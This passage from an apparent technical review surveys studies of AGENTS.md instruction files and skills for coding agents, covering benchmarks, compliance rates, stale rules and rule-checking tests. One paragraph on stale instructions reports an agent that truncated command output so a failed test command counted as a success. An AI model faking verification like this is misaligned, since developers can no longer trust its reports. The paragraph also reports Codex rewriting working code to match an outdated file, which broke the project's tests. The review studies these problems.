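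The file's location may also matter. Osmani, in *Stop Using /init for AGENTS.md*, recommends a hierarchy of small files, each beside the code it describes, so that an agent gets only what is relevant. Lulla and colleagues and Khatri, whose study comes next, both excluded projects with this arrangement, so their results apply to a single file at the root.

### Four near-misses

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, by Khatri, is a much smaller study than CTXBENCH but looks more closely at why agents fail. Khatri used three Python projects: pdm, a package manager; the server library for Google's Firebase services; and opshin, a specialised compiler. Their AGENTS.md files ran from 248 to 1,236 words. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks, and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted the same 15 and two more. An attempt passed only if its code passed all of the original pull request's tests, which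 the agent never saw.

There were again three conditions. In the first, the agent had no instruction file. In the second, it received the whole AGENTS.md with its instructions. In the third, it could open a set of topic files when it wanted to. For opshin this was the same text as AGENTS.md, delivered differently. For the other two projects it was an automatically generated wiki about 10 and 18 times as long as the AGENTS.md. Each agent attempted each task three times in each condition. After Khatri excluded three failed runs and repeated measurements were in place, 288 evaluated runs remained:

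| Agent | No file | Whole AGENTS.md | Files opened on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 24 of 45 (53.3%) | 25 of 45 (55.6%) | 25 of 45 (55.6%) |
| Codex | 30 of 51 (58.8%) | 29 of 51 (56.9%) | 27 of 51 (52.9%) |

The differences are well within what chance would produce, and even the much longer wikis did not help. However, with so few tasks, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of 10 points.

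Khatri then examined four tasks that an agent had nearly solved, failing only one to four tests. If agents were failing because they lacked a fact, an AGENTS.md file had the best chance of helping on these tasks.

- In opshin task 510, the agent had to add an optimisation for values that can have one of several types. It built the whole thing but introduced a bug that made some results wrong.
- In Firebase task 907, the library had to refresh its login credentials in advance. The agent instead made it try again after a request had failed. Its code passed 109 tests and failed one.
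- In opshin task 554, the compiler had to reject certain arguments belonging to an older version, V2. The agent had learned the rule for V3 from the code, but connected the check wrongly.
- In opshin task 593, the compiler had to work out from checks in a program what type a value must have. The agent did not manage the reasoning about types that this required.

Khatri concludes that the agents lacked implementation skill, such as choosing the right design and connecting its parts exactly, rather than facts about the repository. To test this, Khatri took the two tasks closest to a matter of convention, 554 and 907, and ran both agents on them another 36 times, with three attempts per task with no file, with the real AGENTS.md and with the wiki. Codex failed all 18 of its attempts. Claude failed every attempt at task 554. On task 907, it passed two of three attempts without a file, one of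 three with AGENTS.md and none with the wiki. Khatri does not conclude from so few runs that the files do harm, but AGENTS.md did not improve either agent's results on either task.

### Skill or knowledge?

Khatri's reading is convincing for tasks 510 and 593, because an agent that builds an entire optimisation but leaves a bug in it probably isn't missing a fact about the project. These failures resemble the bug in which two threads occasionally corrupt the buffer pool.

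Task 907 is harder to classify. ecosyste.ms' *firebase/firebase-admin-python issues and pull requests* lists the original change under the title "Refresh credentials before enqueueing first task", which describes the design decision that the agent got wrong. Khatri calls this a choice of pattern rather than secret knowledge, and Claude sometimes got it right without help. Still, an experienced engineer might put this kind of rule in an instruction file, telling the agent to refresh credentials early rather than wait for a failure.

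The real file, added to the Firebase project in the pull request *chore* (jonathanedey, 2025), was less specific. It describes directories and modules, such as which one contains the code for outgoing web requests. The same developer opened the pull request for task 907, and the two pull requests have consecutive numbers. So a developer who was about to make the right decision had just written an instruction file that didn't include it. This is hardly a mistake, because nobody writing a general guide can list every decision a future task might need. But the extra runs therefore tested a file that probably lacked the relevant knowledge.

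Khatri describes the gap in task 554 as one of exact behavioural specification, but a specification is also information. The agent may have known what the check had to do and failed to write it, or it may have misunderstood which arguments to reject. Adding one sentence with the missing decision to the file and running the task again would test this. A pass would mean the agent had lacked knowledge, while another failure would mean Khatri is right about that task. Khatri acknowledges that the study leaves open whether a file written for a specific task would help.

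Gloaguen and colleagues rewrote the task descriptions of SWE-bench Lite in the same way as those of CTXBENCH, with clear steps and expected behaviour. Without any instruction file, GPT-5.2's pass rate rose from 57.0% to 70.8%, and Qwen3-30B-Coder's from 30.3% to 46.9%. The gains, 13.8 and 16.6 points, are roughly twice the largest gain from instruction files on CTXBENCH, the 7.9 points that the developers' files added for Qwen3-30B-Coder. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the model that wrote the new descriptions could see the correct solution, although it was told not to give it away. The descriptions may also have helped mainly by stating what the tests would check. Still, many of the failures on the original tasks did not come from a lack of skill, since the same models succeeded once they had better information.

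Khatri's conclusion is therefore too broad if it means that written knowledge cannot help with real programming tasks. It is better supported as a claim about general guides to well-documented Python projects, which seldom contain the fact needed to fix a given bug. As Gloaguen and colleagues point out, a model is also less likely to need a file for Python, because its training data contain so much about the language and its tools. Files could help more with a rare language or an unusual processor.

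### A warning about slow tests

One line in opshin's AGENTS.md, a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes, did seem to change how Claude worked. Claude ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the file, 2.44 times with the whole file, and 1.67 times with the same text available on demand. The average time per attempt fell from about 45 minutes to 34 with either version. Instead of running everything, Claude picked out the tests relevant to its change.

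Khatri found this only after searching the results for an explanation of the shorter times, and it concerns just a handful of tasks. Claude ran the full suite less often on three of the four tasks that Khatri could compare, and slightly more often on the fourth. Codex was no faster on opshin with the file, and Claude was slower with it on Firebase, whose tests are quick. The effect is still plausible, because an agent can find out that a test suite is slow only by running it, so a single sentence in the file can save it 20 minutes or more. Collins would call this kind of local fact relational knowledge.

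### Different agents, different tasks

An instruction file can change the result only on tasks that the agent sometimes passes and sometimes fails. Most of Khatri's tasks were either so easy that the agent always passed or too hard for a file to help. To find more useful tasks, Khatri tried 84 candidates on Codex and added four borderline ones. On those four, Codex passed 7 of 12 attempts without a file and 5 of 12 in each of the other conditions.

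Task difficulty was broadly similar for the two agents, with a correlation of 0.75 between their pass rates, but 6 of the 15 shared tasks were borderline for only one of them. On pdm task 3790, Claude passed four of nine attempts across the three conditions and Codex passed none. On pdm task 3769, Claude passed all nine and Codex passed six. A set of tasks chosen to suit one agent may therefore be a poor test of whether instruction files help another.

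Khatri's suggestion that this could explain why earlier studies disagreed seems doubtful. Khatri says Lulla and colleagues tested Codex and Gloaguen and colleagues tested Claude, but two of the four combinations in CTXBENCH were Codex with an OpenAI model. The two studies also disagree about time and cost, not correctness, which Lulla and colleagues did not measure, and an agent can waste both time and money on a task it always passes.

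The finding matters more for how long these results will last, because which tasks are borderline also changes when a new model replaces an old one. All the models in these studies now have successors. The experiments tested Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, but by October 2026 Zarzycki was using Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 to classify instruction files. A newer model may fix the bug in the opshin optimisation without help, in which case that task can no longer measure transfer. It may also make better use of a subtle instruction. But even a newer model will start without the information that opshin's tests take 20 minutes.

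## Project rules in a 108,000-line C# system, and whether agents keep to them

The instruction files in the Python experiments were mostly general guides. *Codified Context* (Vasilopoulos, 2026) describes a project with far more written knowledge. The project is a multiplayer simulation in C# whose players' computers must agree on every event. Claude Code wrote all 108,256 lines of code in 283 sessions across 70 days of part-time work. Vasilopoulos, who directed the agent, has a background in chemistry rather than software engineering.

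By the end, the project had about 26,200 lines of text for agents, roughly one for every four lines of code:

| Layer | Size | When an agent reads it |
|---|---|---|
| The "constitution": rules, naming conventions, build commands, known failures | 1 file, about 660 lines | In every session |
| Specialist agents for subjects such as networking | 19 files, about 9,300 lines | When a task touches their subject |
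| Specifications, each for one part of the system | 34 files, about 16,250 lines including the search program | When an agent searches for them |

The constitution includes a table that matches parts of the code to specialist agents, so a change to the network code should bring in the networking agent. More than half of each specialist's file is facts about the project, such as formulas and known bugs, and the rest is instructions for how the agent should behave.

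### How a bug became a written rule

For the first ten days, the project had only a constitution of about 100 lines. Vasilopoulos added most of the specialists in response to failures, starting with networking and screen coordinates, where debugging failed most often. One of the paper's guidelines is to write down anything the developer has had to explain twice.

The in-game shop is the clearest example. At first it sent all network messages by a method that doesn't guarantee delivery. This works for cursor positions, because a new one soon replaces any that gets lost. But when a "shop closed" message got lost, the shop window stayed on the player's screen. Guaranteeing delivery of every message fixed this but used too much bandwidth, because the game sent cursor positions 60 times a second. Over several attempts, Vasilopoulos worked out by hand which messages needed which method.

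A 126-line specification records the lesson and includes a decision tree for choosing the method. When an agent built the next feature of this kind, a selection dial, it followed the tree and chose the correct method the first time. The specification is valuable because it records when each method applies. A rule that always required guaranteed delivery would have led the agent to repeat the second mistake.

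The paper describes three other cases:

- **Saved games.** The game keeps permanent data on disk and temporary data in memory. Mixing them up could make a temporary bonus permanent. A 283-line specification explains the difference and came up in 74 sessions. Agents built five later features that touched saved data, and Vasilopoulos reports no bugs in saving.
- **Dropped items.** Before a redesign of the equipment system, a search for documentation on dropped items found nothing. The agent read about ten source files and wrote the missing specification before it changed any code.
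- **Random numbers.** Each computer must calculate the same "random" result in combat. After a change to the game's clocks, the results diverged, and five attempts at a fix failed. The networking specialist, whose file explains the theory in about 915 lines, then found three faults. It also recommended replacing time in the calculation with a shared count of shots, which solved the problem.

### What the cases can show without a control group

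Vasilopoulos claims no causal effect, and none of the four cases includes a second run without the text. The agent that built the dial could also have learned from the finished shop code in the same repository. In the random-number case, Vasilopoulos had already narrowed the problem down from logs before calling in the specialist. There is no way to know how many save bugs the project would have had without the specification. Vasilopoulos chose the cases to illustrate different ways the files helped, so they give little evidence of how often the files failed to help.

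Making the request for the dial again, with and without the 126-line file, could answer the question in that case. Vasilopoulos calls controlled tests of each layer the most immediate priority.

The study shows that one person could build and maintain a system of this size with such files, and that keeping the files up to date took one to two hours a week. It also shows how written knowledge can fail to help even if it was correct when written. An agent may not read it, may read it and do something else, or may follow it after changes to the code have made it out of date.

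### Rules that agents don't read

Agents searched the specifications in 218 of the 283 sessions. The other 65 sessions may not have needed them. The search matches only keywords, so a request worded differently from the right document could miss it. Vasilopoulos also found that people forget to call the right specialist, so the constitution includes an instruction for the agent to consult the table before making changes.

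The harness can also cut text from files it loads automatically. Griffiths notes that Codex cuts off instructions beyond its size limit. Because Codex starts with the root file, the missing text would come from the folders nearest the code, where developers put their most specific rules. Agents are even more likely to miss rules in other documents. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) cites a study which found that agents rarely look up a repository's contribution rules on their own.

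### Rules that agents read but don't follow

Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, checked 2,053 rules from instruction files against changes agents had made to real projects. For each rule, a language model wrote a script to check the changed files for compliance. Compliance averaged 59.8% across rules, but agents always followed 54.4% of the rules and never followed 37.3%.

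The true split is probably less extreme, because about a quarter of the rules applied to only one change, so their rate had to be 0% or 100%. But even among rules with at least five relevant changes, 86.2% were at one extreme or the other.

Faulty scripts are a bigger problem. Voria and colleagues inspected 94 scripts and found that only 67 tested the rule correctly. The most common mistake was to treat an example in the instruction file, such as a particular file name, as a requirement. Such a script can reject every change, even one that follows the rule, so agents may have followed some of the rules they were recorded as never following. Other scripts reported compliance when there was nothing to check, which would make compliance look higher than it was, although the researchers tried to filter out these cases.

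Only nine of the 2,053 rules concerned performance, so the study provides very little evidence about high-performance programming. Compliance with the 40 architectural rules averaged just 38.2%, but the difference from other categories was not statistically significant.

High compliance doesn't prove that a rule has an effect either. In Griffiths's small experiment for the Agentic AI Foundation, no run touched the protected files, with or without the AGENTS.md, so the agent did not need the ban. An instruction to keep changes within the task seems to have been more useful. On the easier task, the agent's changes were 26% smaller with the file. Griffiths attributes this to that instruction because the agent left out defensive code that nobody had asked for. But Griffiths did not test the instruction separately, and the experiment covered only one repository and one agent, as Kearns (2026)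 points out in *Writing an effective AGENTS.md*.

### More text and longer sessions

Developers often worry that agents will overlook a rule in a long file. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested this in 1,650 Claude Code sessions. The file told the agent to begin every new or changed function with the comment `// @tracked`. Without the file, the comment appeared in none of 1,669 functions. With Sonnet 4.6, the results for different file lengths were:

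| Length of file | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|
| 25 lines | 60.0% |
| 100 lines | 65.2% |
| 250 lines | 67.7% |
| 500 lines | 64.0% |

These differences are small enough to be due to chance, and a further analysis favoured no effect of length. But McMillan measured compliance with only one rule, and the rest of each file was ordinary project guidance. An agent that has to satisfy fifty rules in the same function might still do worse. Vasilopoulos's constitution is also longer than any of the files McMillan tested.

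Compliance did fall within a session. On average, the odds that a function had the comment (the chance that it did divided by the chance that it did not) fell by about 5.6% with each function the agent wrote:

odds after n more functions = starting odds × 0.944ⁿ

If an agent starts at 75%, or odds of 3 to 1, this formula gives about 63% ten functions later. Real sessions were less regular, with the odds falling by about 17% per function when the agent built an analytics dashboard but showing no steady decline in a login task. In sessions with at least one omission, the first typically came at the fourth function.

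McMillan noticed this pattern during the analysis and had not set out to test it. The kind of code may explain part of it, because compliance stayed high throughout in page and layout files but fell in smaller components in two of the tasks. The sessions were also short, with about 25 functions at most.

Sharma has run agent workflows that lasted more than a week and others with over 200 agents at once. Sharma says developers began writing rules down because they no longer watched each step and so could not correct the agent as it worked. But nothing in the agent enforces the rules, so a developer who isn't watching may not notice a violation until much later, if at all.

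### Rules that are out of date

Vasilopoulos calls outdated specifications the project's main failure. At least twice, they led agents to write code that conflicted with recent changes. In one case, a combat specification still listed old data fields, and the agent used them in the damage calculation. The code looked correct, and the error appeared only in testing.

The paper's sample specification may contain another example. It bases random numbers on a seed, a player and a shot count, but still lists synchronised time as a requirement. The game may need that time for something else, but an agent could take the line as a reason to put time back into the calculation.

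Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, tested how agents handle outdated conventions. In each of 40 small Python projects, the instruction file asked for one convention and all the existing code used another. When Claude Code and Codex added a feature, they followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually still obeyed the file. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

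This is much higher than the 59.8% that Voria and colleagues found in real projects. The projects behind the higher figure were tiny, and every task called directly for the conventions, which may explain part of the gap. Agents can follow written rules closely, including wrong ones.

Xu and Wu added an instruction to the user's own instruction file for the agent to follow the existing code if the documentation disagreed with it, and to report the conflict. The share of choices that matched the existing code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and Codex stopped rewriting that code. However, the experiment covered only cases where the documentation was out of date. If a team had just adopted a new convention and most of its code still used the old one, an agent following this instruction would continue the old practice.

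An outdated rule can also waste work without affecting the result. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) took three outdated instructions from real projects and had agents fix bugs with the original instruction, a corrected version or none. One instruction gave a test command for a folder that no longer existed. Agents used the old folder in 78 of 80 runs and fixed the bug in 79. But in 19 of Sonnet 5.5's 40 runs, its first check of the fix ran no tests. The agent had shortened the command's output in a way that made the failed command count as a success. Sonnet also averaged 7.8 tool calls per run, compared with 5.8 with the corrected instruction.

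Another instruction named a code file that had moved, but it had no effect because no task needed that file. Removing an outdated line was less reliable than correcting it. In the third project, agents still guessed the old folder in 20 of 80 runs after the line was removed.

No agent corrected an instruction file in any of the 732 runs, and most did not mention the outdated line in their final report. The agents had been asked only to fix a bug. Agents do edit instruction files when developers ask them to. Sharma found that commits declaring AI authorship rose from 6% of changes to these files in late 2025 to 22% in October and November 2026 among the most popular repositories, excluding one unusual project. Vasilopoulos uses a script that warns the agent at the start of a session if code has changed but its specification has not.

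### Turning a rule into a test

If a program can check a rule, the project doesn't have to rely on the agent to remember it. Kearns recommends moving such rules out of prose and into automatic checks. A common example is the rule that an application's interface must not call the database directly, because all access should go through a service layer that checks permissions.

The developer first has to decide what the words mean in this project. Suppose that the interface is in `app/ui`, the database code is in `app/database`, and a "call" begins with an import, the line that makes another module's code available. A test can then read every interface file and look for forbidden imports:

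```python
import ast
from pathlib import Path

def test_ui_does_not_import_database():
    for path in Path("app/ui").rglob("*.py"):
        for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(path.read_text())):
            names = []
            if isinstance(node, ast.Import):
                names = [a.name for a in node.names]
            elif isinstance(node, ast.ImportFrom):
                names = [f"{node.module}.{a.name}" for a in node.names]
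            for name in names:
                assert not name.startswith("app.database"), (
                    f"{path} imports {name}. Use app.services instead."
                )
```

The developer should add a forbidden import once to confirm that the test fails, then set up the repository to block any change that fails the test. The agent learns from the error message what to do instead. Keeping the rule in AGENTS.md is still worthwhile, because the agent can then get the design right before it writes any code.

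The test doesn't catch every violation of the rule. It misses relative imports such as `from ..database import find_user`, and it misses cases where the interface opens the database through an outside library. If someone renames `app/ui`, the test finds no files and passes, much like the outdated test command. A second check that the folder contains files would prevent this.

*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) automates the translation. The tool reads an instruction file and generates checks that can block forbidden commands, search the code for banned patterns or trace which modules depend on each other. When the agent breaks a rule, it gets an error message and can correct itself. On 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, compliance was 88.3%, compared with 67.0% when the agent only received the rules as text. Compliance was lower still, at 50.3%, when a language model reviewed the work against the rules.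 Someone should still inspect the generated checks, because many of the scripts in Voria's study were wrong, although a fairly small model wrote those.

### Rules that need judgement

Voria and colleagues checked a sample of instructions by hand and found 1,145 that were explicit and described a concrete action. Only 585 of these could be verified from the files an agent changed. An instruction to run a formatting tool, for example, may leave no trace in those files. The project can often solve this easily by running the tool itself before it accepts a change.

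Rules about the purpose of code are harder to check. The instruction file for VS Code forbids a component from using another component's stored data as a shortcut. Import lines don't show whether code does this, so ContextCov uses a language model to check and issues a warning instead of blocking the change. Treude and Baltes similarly note in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) that instruction files contain team conventions that are hard to express as searches of the code.

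Many expert rules are hard to check automatically because it is hard to specify when they apply. In Vasilopoulos's game, a test could check that every network message declares a delivery method and that "shop closed" uses guaranteed delivery. But it couldn't determine whether a new kind of message can safely get lost, because that depends on what the player would see.

The same is true of the message-passing program from earlier. A test can send messages through `src/dispatch/` and fail if the code allocates memory on the paths the test exercises. But whether a buffer pool is worth having depends on the sizes of real messages, which may not be recorded in the repository. A script could compare recorded sizes with a limit, but an expert would first have to know that size matters and choose the limit.

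Some rules become easy to check only after someone has discovered them. A short test could now reject any use of time in the game's random-number calculation, but Vasilopoulos had no reason to write it before the bug.

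## Written procedures for specialised tasks: SkillsBench and the Next.js test

General guides did little for agents fixing bugs in Python projects, but a skill can set out a complete method for one kind of problem. *SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such skills help on specialised work, from detecting earthquakes in seismic records to filling in court forms. The average gain was 16.6 percentage points, about twice the largest gain from instruction files in the bug-fixing studies.

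### Tasks and results

The current version of SkillsBench has 87 tasks in eight fields. Contributors from universities and companies submitted 400 candidate tasks, each with data, a reference solution, automatic tests and one or more skills. The maintainers accepted 22% of them. They estimate that a typical specialist would need between one and four hours for 53 tasks and longer for another 28.

People had to write the task instructions themselves, but the skills only had to be correct and useful for similar tasks. "Curated" therefore means that people chose and checked the skills, possibly after a model had helped write them.

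Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of harness and model. Each attempted every task three times without skills and three times with the curated ones, for 9,396 runs in total. The average pass rate was 33.9% without skills and 50.5% with them. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. In the same harness, GLM 5.1 with skills (58.4%) did better than GPT-5.5 without them (51.5%).

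Three combinations also attempted the tasks with skills that the agent had written for itself:

| Agent and model | No skills | Curated skills | Self-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 61.2% | 34.9% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 66.5% | 35.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 60.8% | 24.5% |

In the current version of SkillsBench, curated skills raised scores by 18.2 to 24.8 points, while self-written skills lowered them by 8.1 to 11.5. The first version, from February 2026, covered 84 tasks and seven combinations and is still widely quoted. It found a similar gain from curated skills, 16.2 points, but self-written skills reduced scores by only 1.3 points on average. The two versions tested self-written skills differently. In the first, the agent wrote down what it knew and then solved the task. In the current one, one session writes the skill and a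 fresh session uses it.

In the first version, gains also differed widely between fields. Skills raised the pass rate from 34.2% to 86.1% in healthcare and from 1.0% to 42.9% in manufacturing, but only from 34.4% to 38.9% in software engineering. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because models see much more software in training than, say, factory procedures. Gains also vary within software. In the current version, the largest gain on any task, from 1.9% to 94.4%, was on a programming task about replaying requests to a language model's cache.

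### A flood-risk task

In one task, the agent must find where rivers flooded, using flow measurements from the United States Geological Survey (USGS). Hydrologists judge a flow by how rare it is at each measuring station rather than by a single threshold for all rivers, because an ordinary day's flow on a large river would be a disaster on a small one. A flow with a return period of T years has a 1/T chance of being reached or exceeded in any year.

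The standard American method starts with the largest flow of each year at a station and takes the logarithms of these values. It then fits a curve called the Pearson Type III distribution, which allows for the fact that extreme floods make the data lopsided. The T-year flow, Q, is given by

log₁₀ Q = m + K × s

where m is the mean of the logarithms and s their standard deviation. The factor K depends on T and on how lopsided the data are. If a station's measured flow exceeds Q, the event was rarer than a T-year flood.

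Without the skill, agents used simple thresholds or fitted the wrong distribution, and passed one of 54 runs (1.9%). The curated skill named the method, gave the exact function calls in SciPy (a Python library for scientific computing), and explained their parameters. With the skill, agents passed 37 of 54 runs (68.5%).

The method is decades old, and the models had very probably read about it. They lacked the judgement that it was the right method for the task, which is close to what this reference calls an applicability condition. However, the skill also identified the right data source and a quirk in how to read it, and the experiment doesn't show how much each piece of guidance helped.

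Skills can also point an agent to a method that doesn't suit the task. Li and colleagues examined tasks on which agents did worse with skills. They found that in some of these, the skill had led the agent to use an elaborate method when a simpler one would have worked. They recommend that skills state when they apply. The losses they list are at most 7.4 percentage points, or four runs in 54, so some may be due to chance.

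### Skills that agents write

For the self-written skills, an agent received the task and Anthropic's guide to writing skills, but not the curated skills. It had to write a procedure without solving the task. A fresh session then attempted the task using that procedure.

Li and colleagues audited a few of these runs, chosen for their extreme results. In 10 of the 12 from Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened or mentioned the skill. An unread skill should leave the pass rate unchanged, so this can't explain the drop by itself. Some runs are also missing, but counting them all as failures would account for no more than about 3 points of the drop.

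Other skills misled the agents that did read them. In a task that asks for the mass of a scanned object, the self-written skill listed the scan's coordinates as millimetres and included a script to convert them. The agents ran the script without question and got a mass that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The curated skill included a warning against this assumption. But the maintainers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading as well, so the task was apparently ambiguous.

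The models in these tests never saw how their skills performed, so the results don't show that models can't write good skills. Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, gave models that feedback. Their system starts from a skill with only generic advice. An agent runs practice tasks with it, reads the record of what went wrong, and writes a new version. A separate reviewer accepts or rejects each new version, and there are at most four per skill. The agent's instructions for this process are also a skill, which the system had already improved in the same way.

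Tao and colleagues tested the finished skills on 83 SkillsBench tasks in October 2026, using Codex with GPT-6 Luna:

| Field (number of tasks) | No skill | Human-curated | Skill∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering (14) | 40.0% | 47.1% | 65.7% |
| Cybersecurity (7) | 51.4% | 68.6% | 51.4% |
| Natural science (14) | 50.0% | 67.1% | 57.1% |
| Finance and economics (9) | 28.9% | 37.8% | 26.7% |
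| Office work (14) | 68.6% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Media (9) | 55.6% | 68.9% | 84.4% |
| Industrial and physical systems (11) | 23.6% | 41.8% | 47.3% |
| Mathematics (5) | 36.0% | 40.0% | 92.0% |
| All (83) | 45.5% | 56.4% | 60.7% |

Skills that GPT-6 Luna wrote without feedback reached only 42.9%. The same model wrote the skills in both cases, so practice and revision made a large difference.

The lead over human-curated skills is less secure. The five mathematics tasks account for about 3.1 of the 4.3 points, and the human-curated skills were clearly better in cybersecurity, natural science and finance. Tao and colleagues also examined tasks that the model never solved alone but solved at least 40% of the time with human-curated skills. The human-curated skills reached 58.5% on these tasks, and Skill∞ reached 29.2%. This selection favours the human-curated skills, but some of them evidently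 contained knowledge that Skill∞ did not discover.

In one experiment on performance, the system wrote a single skill for three GPU programming problems from KernelBench, where the agent must replace a reference program with a faster one. The agent's programs ran on average 1.62 times as fast as the reference with the skill, and 1.02 times as fast without it. Nearly all of the gain came from two of the problems. The system tuned the skill for these three problems, so the result provides little evidence about whether the skill would speed up other GPU code.

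### Length and organisation

Li and colleagues grouped the SkillsBench tasks by the total length of their skills:

| Length of skills | Gain in points | With skills | No skills | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact | 19.0 | 56.6% | 37.6% | 22 |
| Standard | 21.5 | 41.2% | 19.8% | 22 |
| Detailed | 14.5 | 53.8% | 39.3% | 38 |
| Comprehensive | 0.7 | 40.0% | 39.3% | 5 |

SkillsBench concludes that focused skills work better than exhaustive ones. In its first version, the group of tasks with the longest skills lost 2.9 points, but that group now contains only five tasks. The groups also differ in more than length, since a task may have long skills because it is complicated. The same problem affects the finding that tasks with one to three skills gained 18 to 19 points and those with four or more gained 10.1. Isolating the effect of length would require shortening a skill and running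 the same task again.

*SkillJuror* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of organisation by comparing two versions of the skills for 82 SkillsBench tasks. Both had the same content, but one put all the instructions in a single file, while the other had a short main file that pointed to supporting files. With the second version, agents opened an average of 3.85 files per run instead of 1.18, partly because there were more files to open. They passed 17 more of 410 runs, a gain of 4.1 percentage points. Splitting the instructions helped less when success depended on an exact output format or a numerical threshold. Such details are perhaps safer in the main file, where an agent that has opened the skill is sure to see them.

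When a task has several skills, the agent also has to combine them. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested different kinds of plan on 41 tasks with at least three skills each. A plan that gave the goal of each stage worked better than one that gave only the order of the skills. For tasks with five or six skills, stating which intermediate results each step needed added a further 3 to 12 points.

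Cheng and colleagues also ran all 87 tasks on nine combinations of model and harness. On 32 of the tasks, the same skills helped some combinations and hurt others. Some of these reversals must be due to chance, but the run records also show agents struggling to carry out procedures that a skill recommended, just as Ryle's poor chess player struggled to apply good advice.

### Smaller gains in ordinary repositories

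*SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests skills on programming work in real repositories and finds almost no average effect. The benchmark has ten generated tasks for each of 98 skills. Four combinations of agent and model attempted every task once with the skill and once without it. The average share of automatic checks passed was 76.6% without the skill and 76.9% with it. This measure is more lenient than a pass rate.

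Four skills helped and two hurt by a statistically significant amount, while the other 92 had no clear effect. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about five of 98 useless skills would appear to have an effect by chance. At least two of the six effects are probably real, however, because they were large and in the same direction in all four combinations. A skill for viper, a library that manages settings in Go programs, raised the score by 17.7 points, and one for asyncio, Python's system for handling many operations at once, lowered it by 17.0.

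The viper case resembles the flood-risk task. In one example, a program had to read settings from several places, with some taking priority over others. Without the skill, the agent wrote its own fragile reader and passed 26.7% of the checks, while with the skill it used the viper library and passed 93.3%. Agents already knew the library, since they used it in 20 of 40 runs without the skill, but they used it in all 40 with the skill.

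A skill for GitHub Actions, a service that runs tests and other jobs automatically, shows how a good template can do harm. One task asked for four files in a folder named `ci/`. The skill contained a template for this kind of file, but the template's first line gave GitHub's usual folder, `.github/workflows/`. The agent followed the template and put the files in the wrong folder, and its score fell from 100% to 12.5%.

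Several differences between the benchmarks probably contribute to the gap in their results. SkillsBench covers many fields in which models have less training, and its maintainers selected high-quality skills. *SWE-Skills-Bench* uses public skills for common programming tools, and its tasks come with detailed requirements that may already contain much of what a skill would add. In its first version, agents passed every task for two of the skills with or without the skill, so those skills could not improve correctness. One covered Python performance and the other covered Spark, a system for processing large datasets.

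The SkillsBench maintainers reject tasks that agents can solve without guidance, and reviewers compare runs with and without the skills before accepting a task. This is a sensible way to study how skills work, but it means the 16.6-point gain was measured on tasks where skills were likely to help. A developer who installs a skill for everyday work should expect a smaller gain.

Han and colleagues conclude that a skill's effect depends on what the agent would have done without it. A skill for the testing tool Vitest raised the score of Codex with GPT-5.4 mini by 41.3 points. Without the skill, that agent installed Vitest in only four of ten runs. In the other six, it submitted code without running the project's tests. The other three combinations of agent and model nearly always installed Vitest unprompted, and the skill had no clear effect on them.

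### New functions in Next.js

In January 2026, Vercel, the company behind the web framework Next.js, tested whether documentation could supply models with facts that appeared after their training. Version 16 of Next.js had introduced functions that were missing from the models' training data. VibeVibe's summary of the test, *AGENTS.md vs Skills*, lists `connection()` and `forbidden()` among them.

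According to Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*, agents passed 100% of the tests when AGENTS.md contained an 8-kilobyte index of the documentation. With the documentation in a skill, they passed at most 79%, and only when explicitly told to use the skill. Without that instruction, they did no better than with no documentation. Atopia Wiki's *Source*, another summary, gives a pass rate of 53% without documentation and reports that agents never opened the skill in 56% of cases.

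Vercel was testing its own product, so the result should be treated with some caution. But the result was not what Vercel expected, and the company had little reason to favour AGENTS.md because it also runs a public directory of skills.

Failure to open the skill only partly explains the result. Agents opened it in 44% of cases, and if they had passed every time they did, the overall pass rate would have been about 74%, not 53%. Either they opened it mainly where they didn't need it, or they read it and still made mistakes. In SkillsBench, Claude Code also often left skills unopened, using them in 68% of its runs, while Codex used them in 99%.

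The text in AGENTS.md gave the agent an instruction as well as new facts. BestHub's *How a Tiny AGENTS.md Change Boosted AI Coding Accuracy* reproduces part of the text, which lists the documentation files and tells the agent to rely on them over what it learned in training. The agent still had to open the right file. The instruction may have mattered as much as the list, because a model trained on an older version of Next.js may not look anything up unless told to.

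Vercel has since built this approach into the product. From version 16.2, Next.js (2026) includes an AGENTS.md in new projects by default. The file contains a warning that this version may differ from the agent's training data and an instruction to read the relevant guide before writing code. Version 16.3 also adds skills, which are for procedures with several steps.

Han and colleagues' explanation is that text helps when the agent would not have used the knowledge without it. This covers both Vercel's rise from 53% to 100%, where the models did not know the functions, and the large gains from the flood-risk and viper skills, where the knowledge was already public. Vercel's result and the small effect of ordinary instruction files on well-documented Python projects are consistent with the narrower idea that text helps most when it contains facts absent from training, but the gains from the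 two skills are not explained by it. New facts meet Han and colleagues' condition until a later model learns them in training. A public method meets it only if the agent tends to overlook it or choose something else, which developers can find out only by watching the agent work. Vercel could test the role of novelty directly by repeating its experiment with functions that the models did know.

### Do curated skills give away the answer?

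A skill could raise the pass rate by containing the solution, so Li and colleagues do not allow skills to include a task's file names, constants or expected outputs, or the exact commands that solve it. An automatic check looks for violations. A skill must also be useful for a whole class of tasks.

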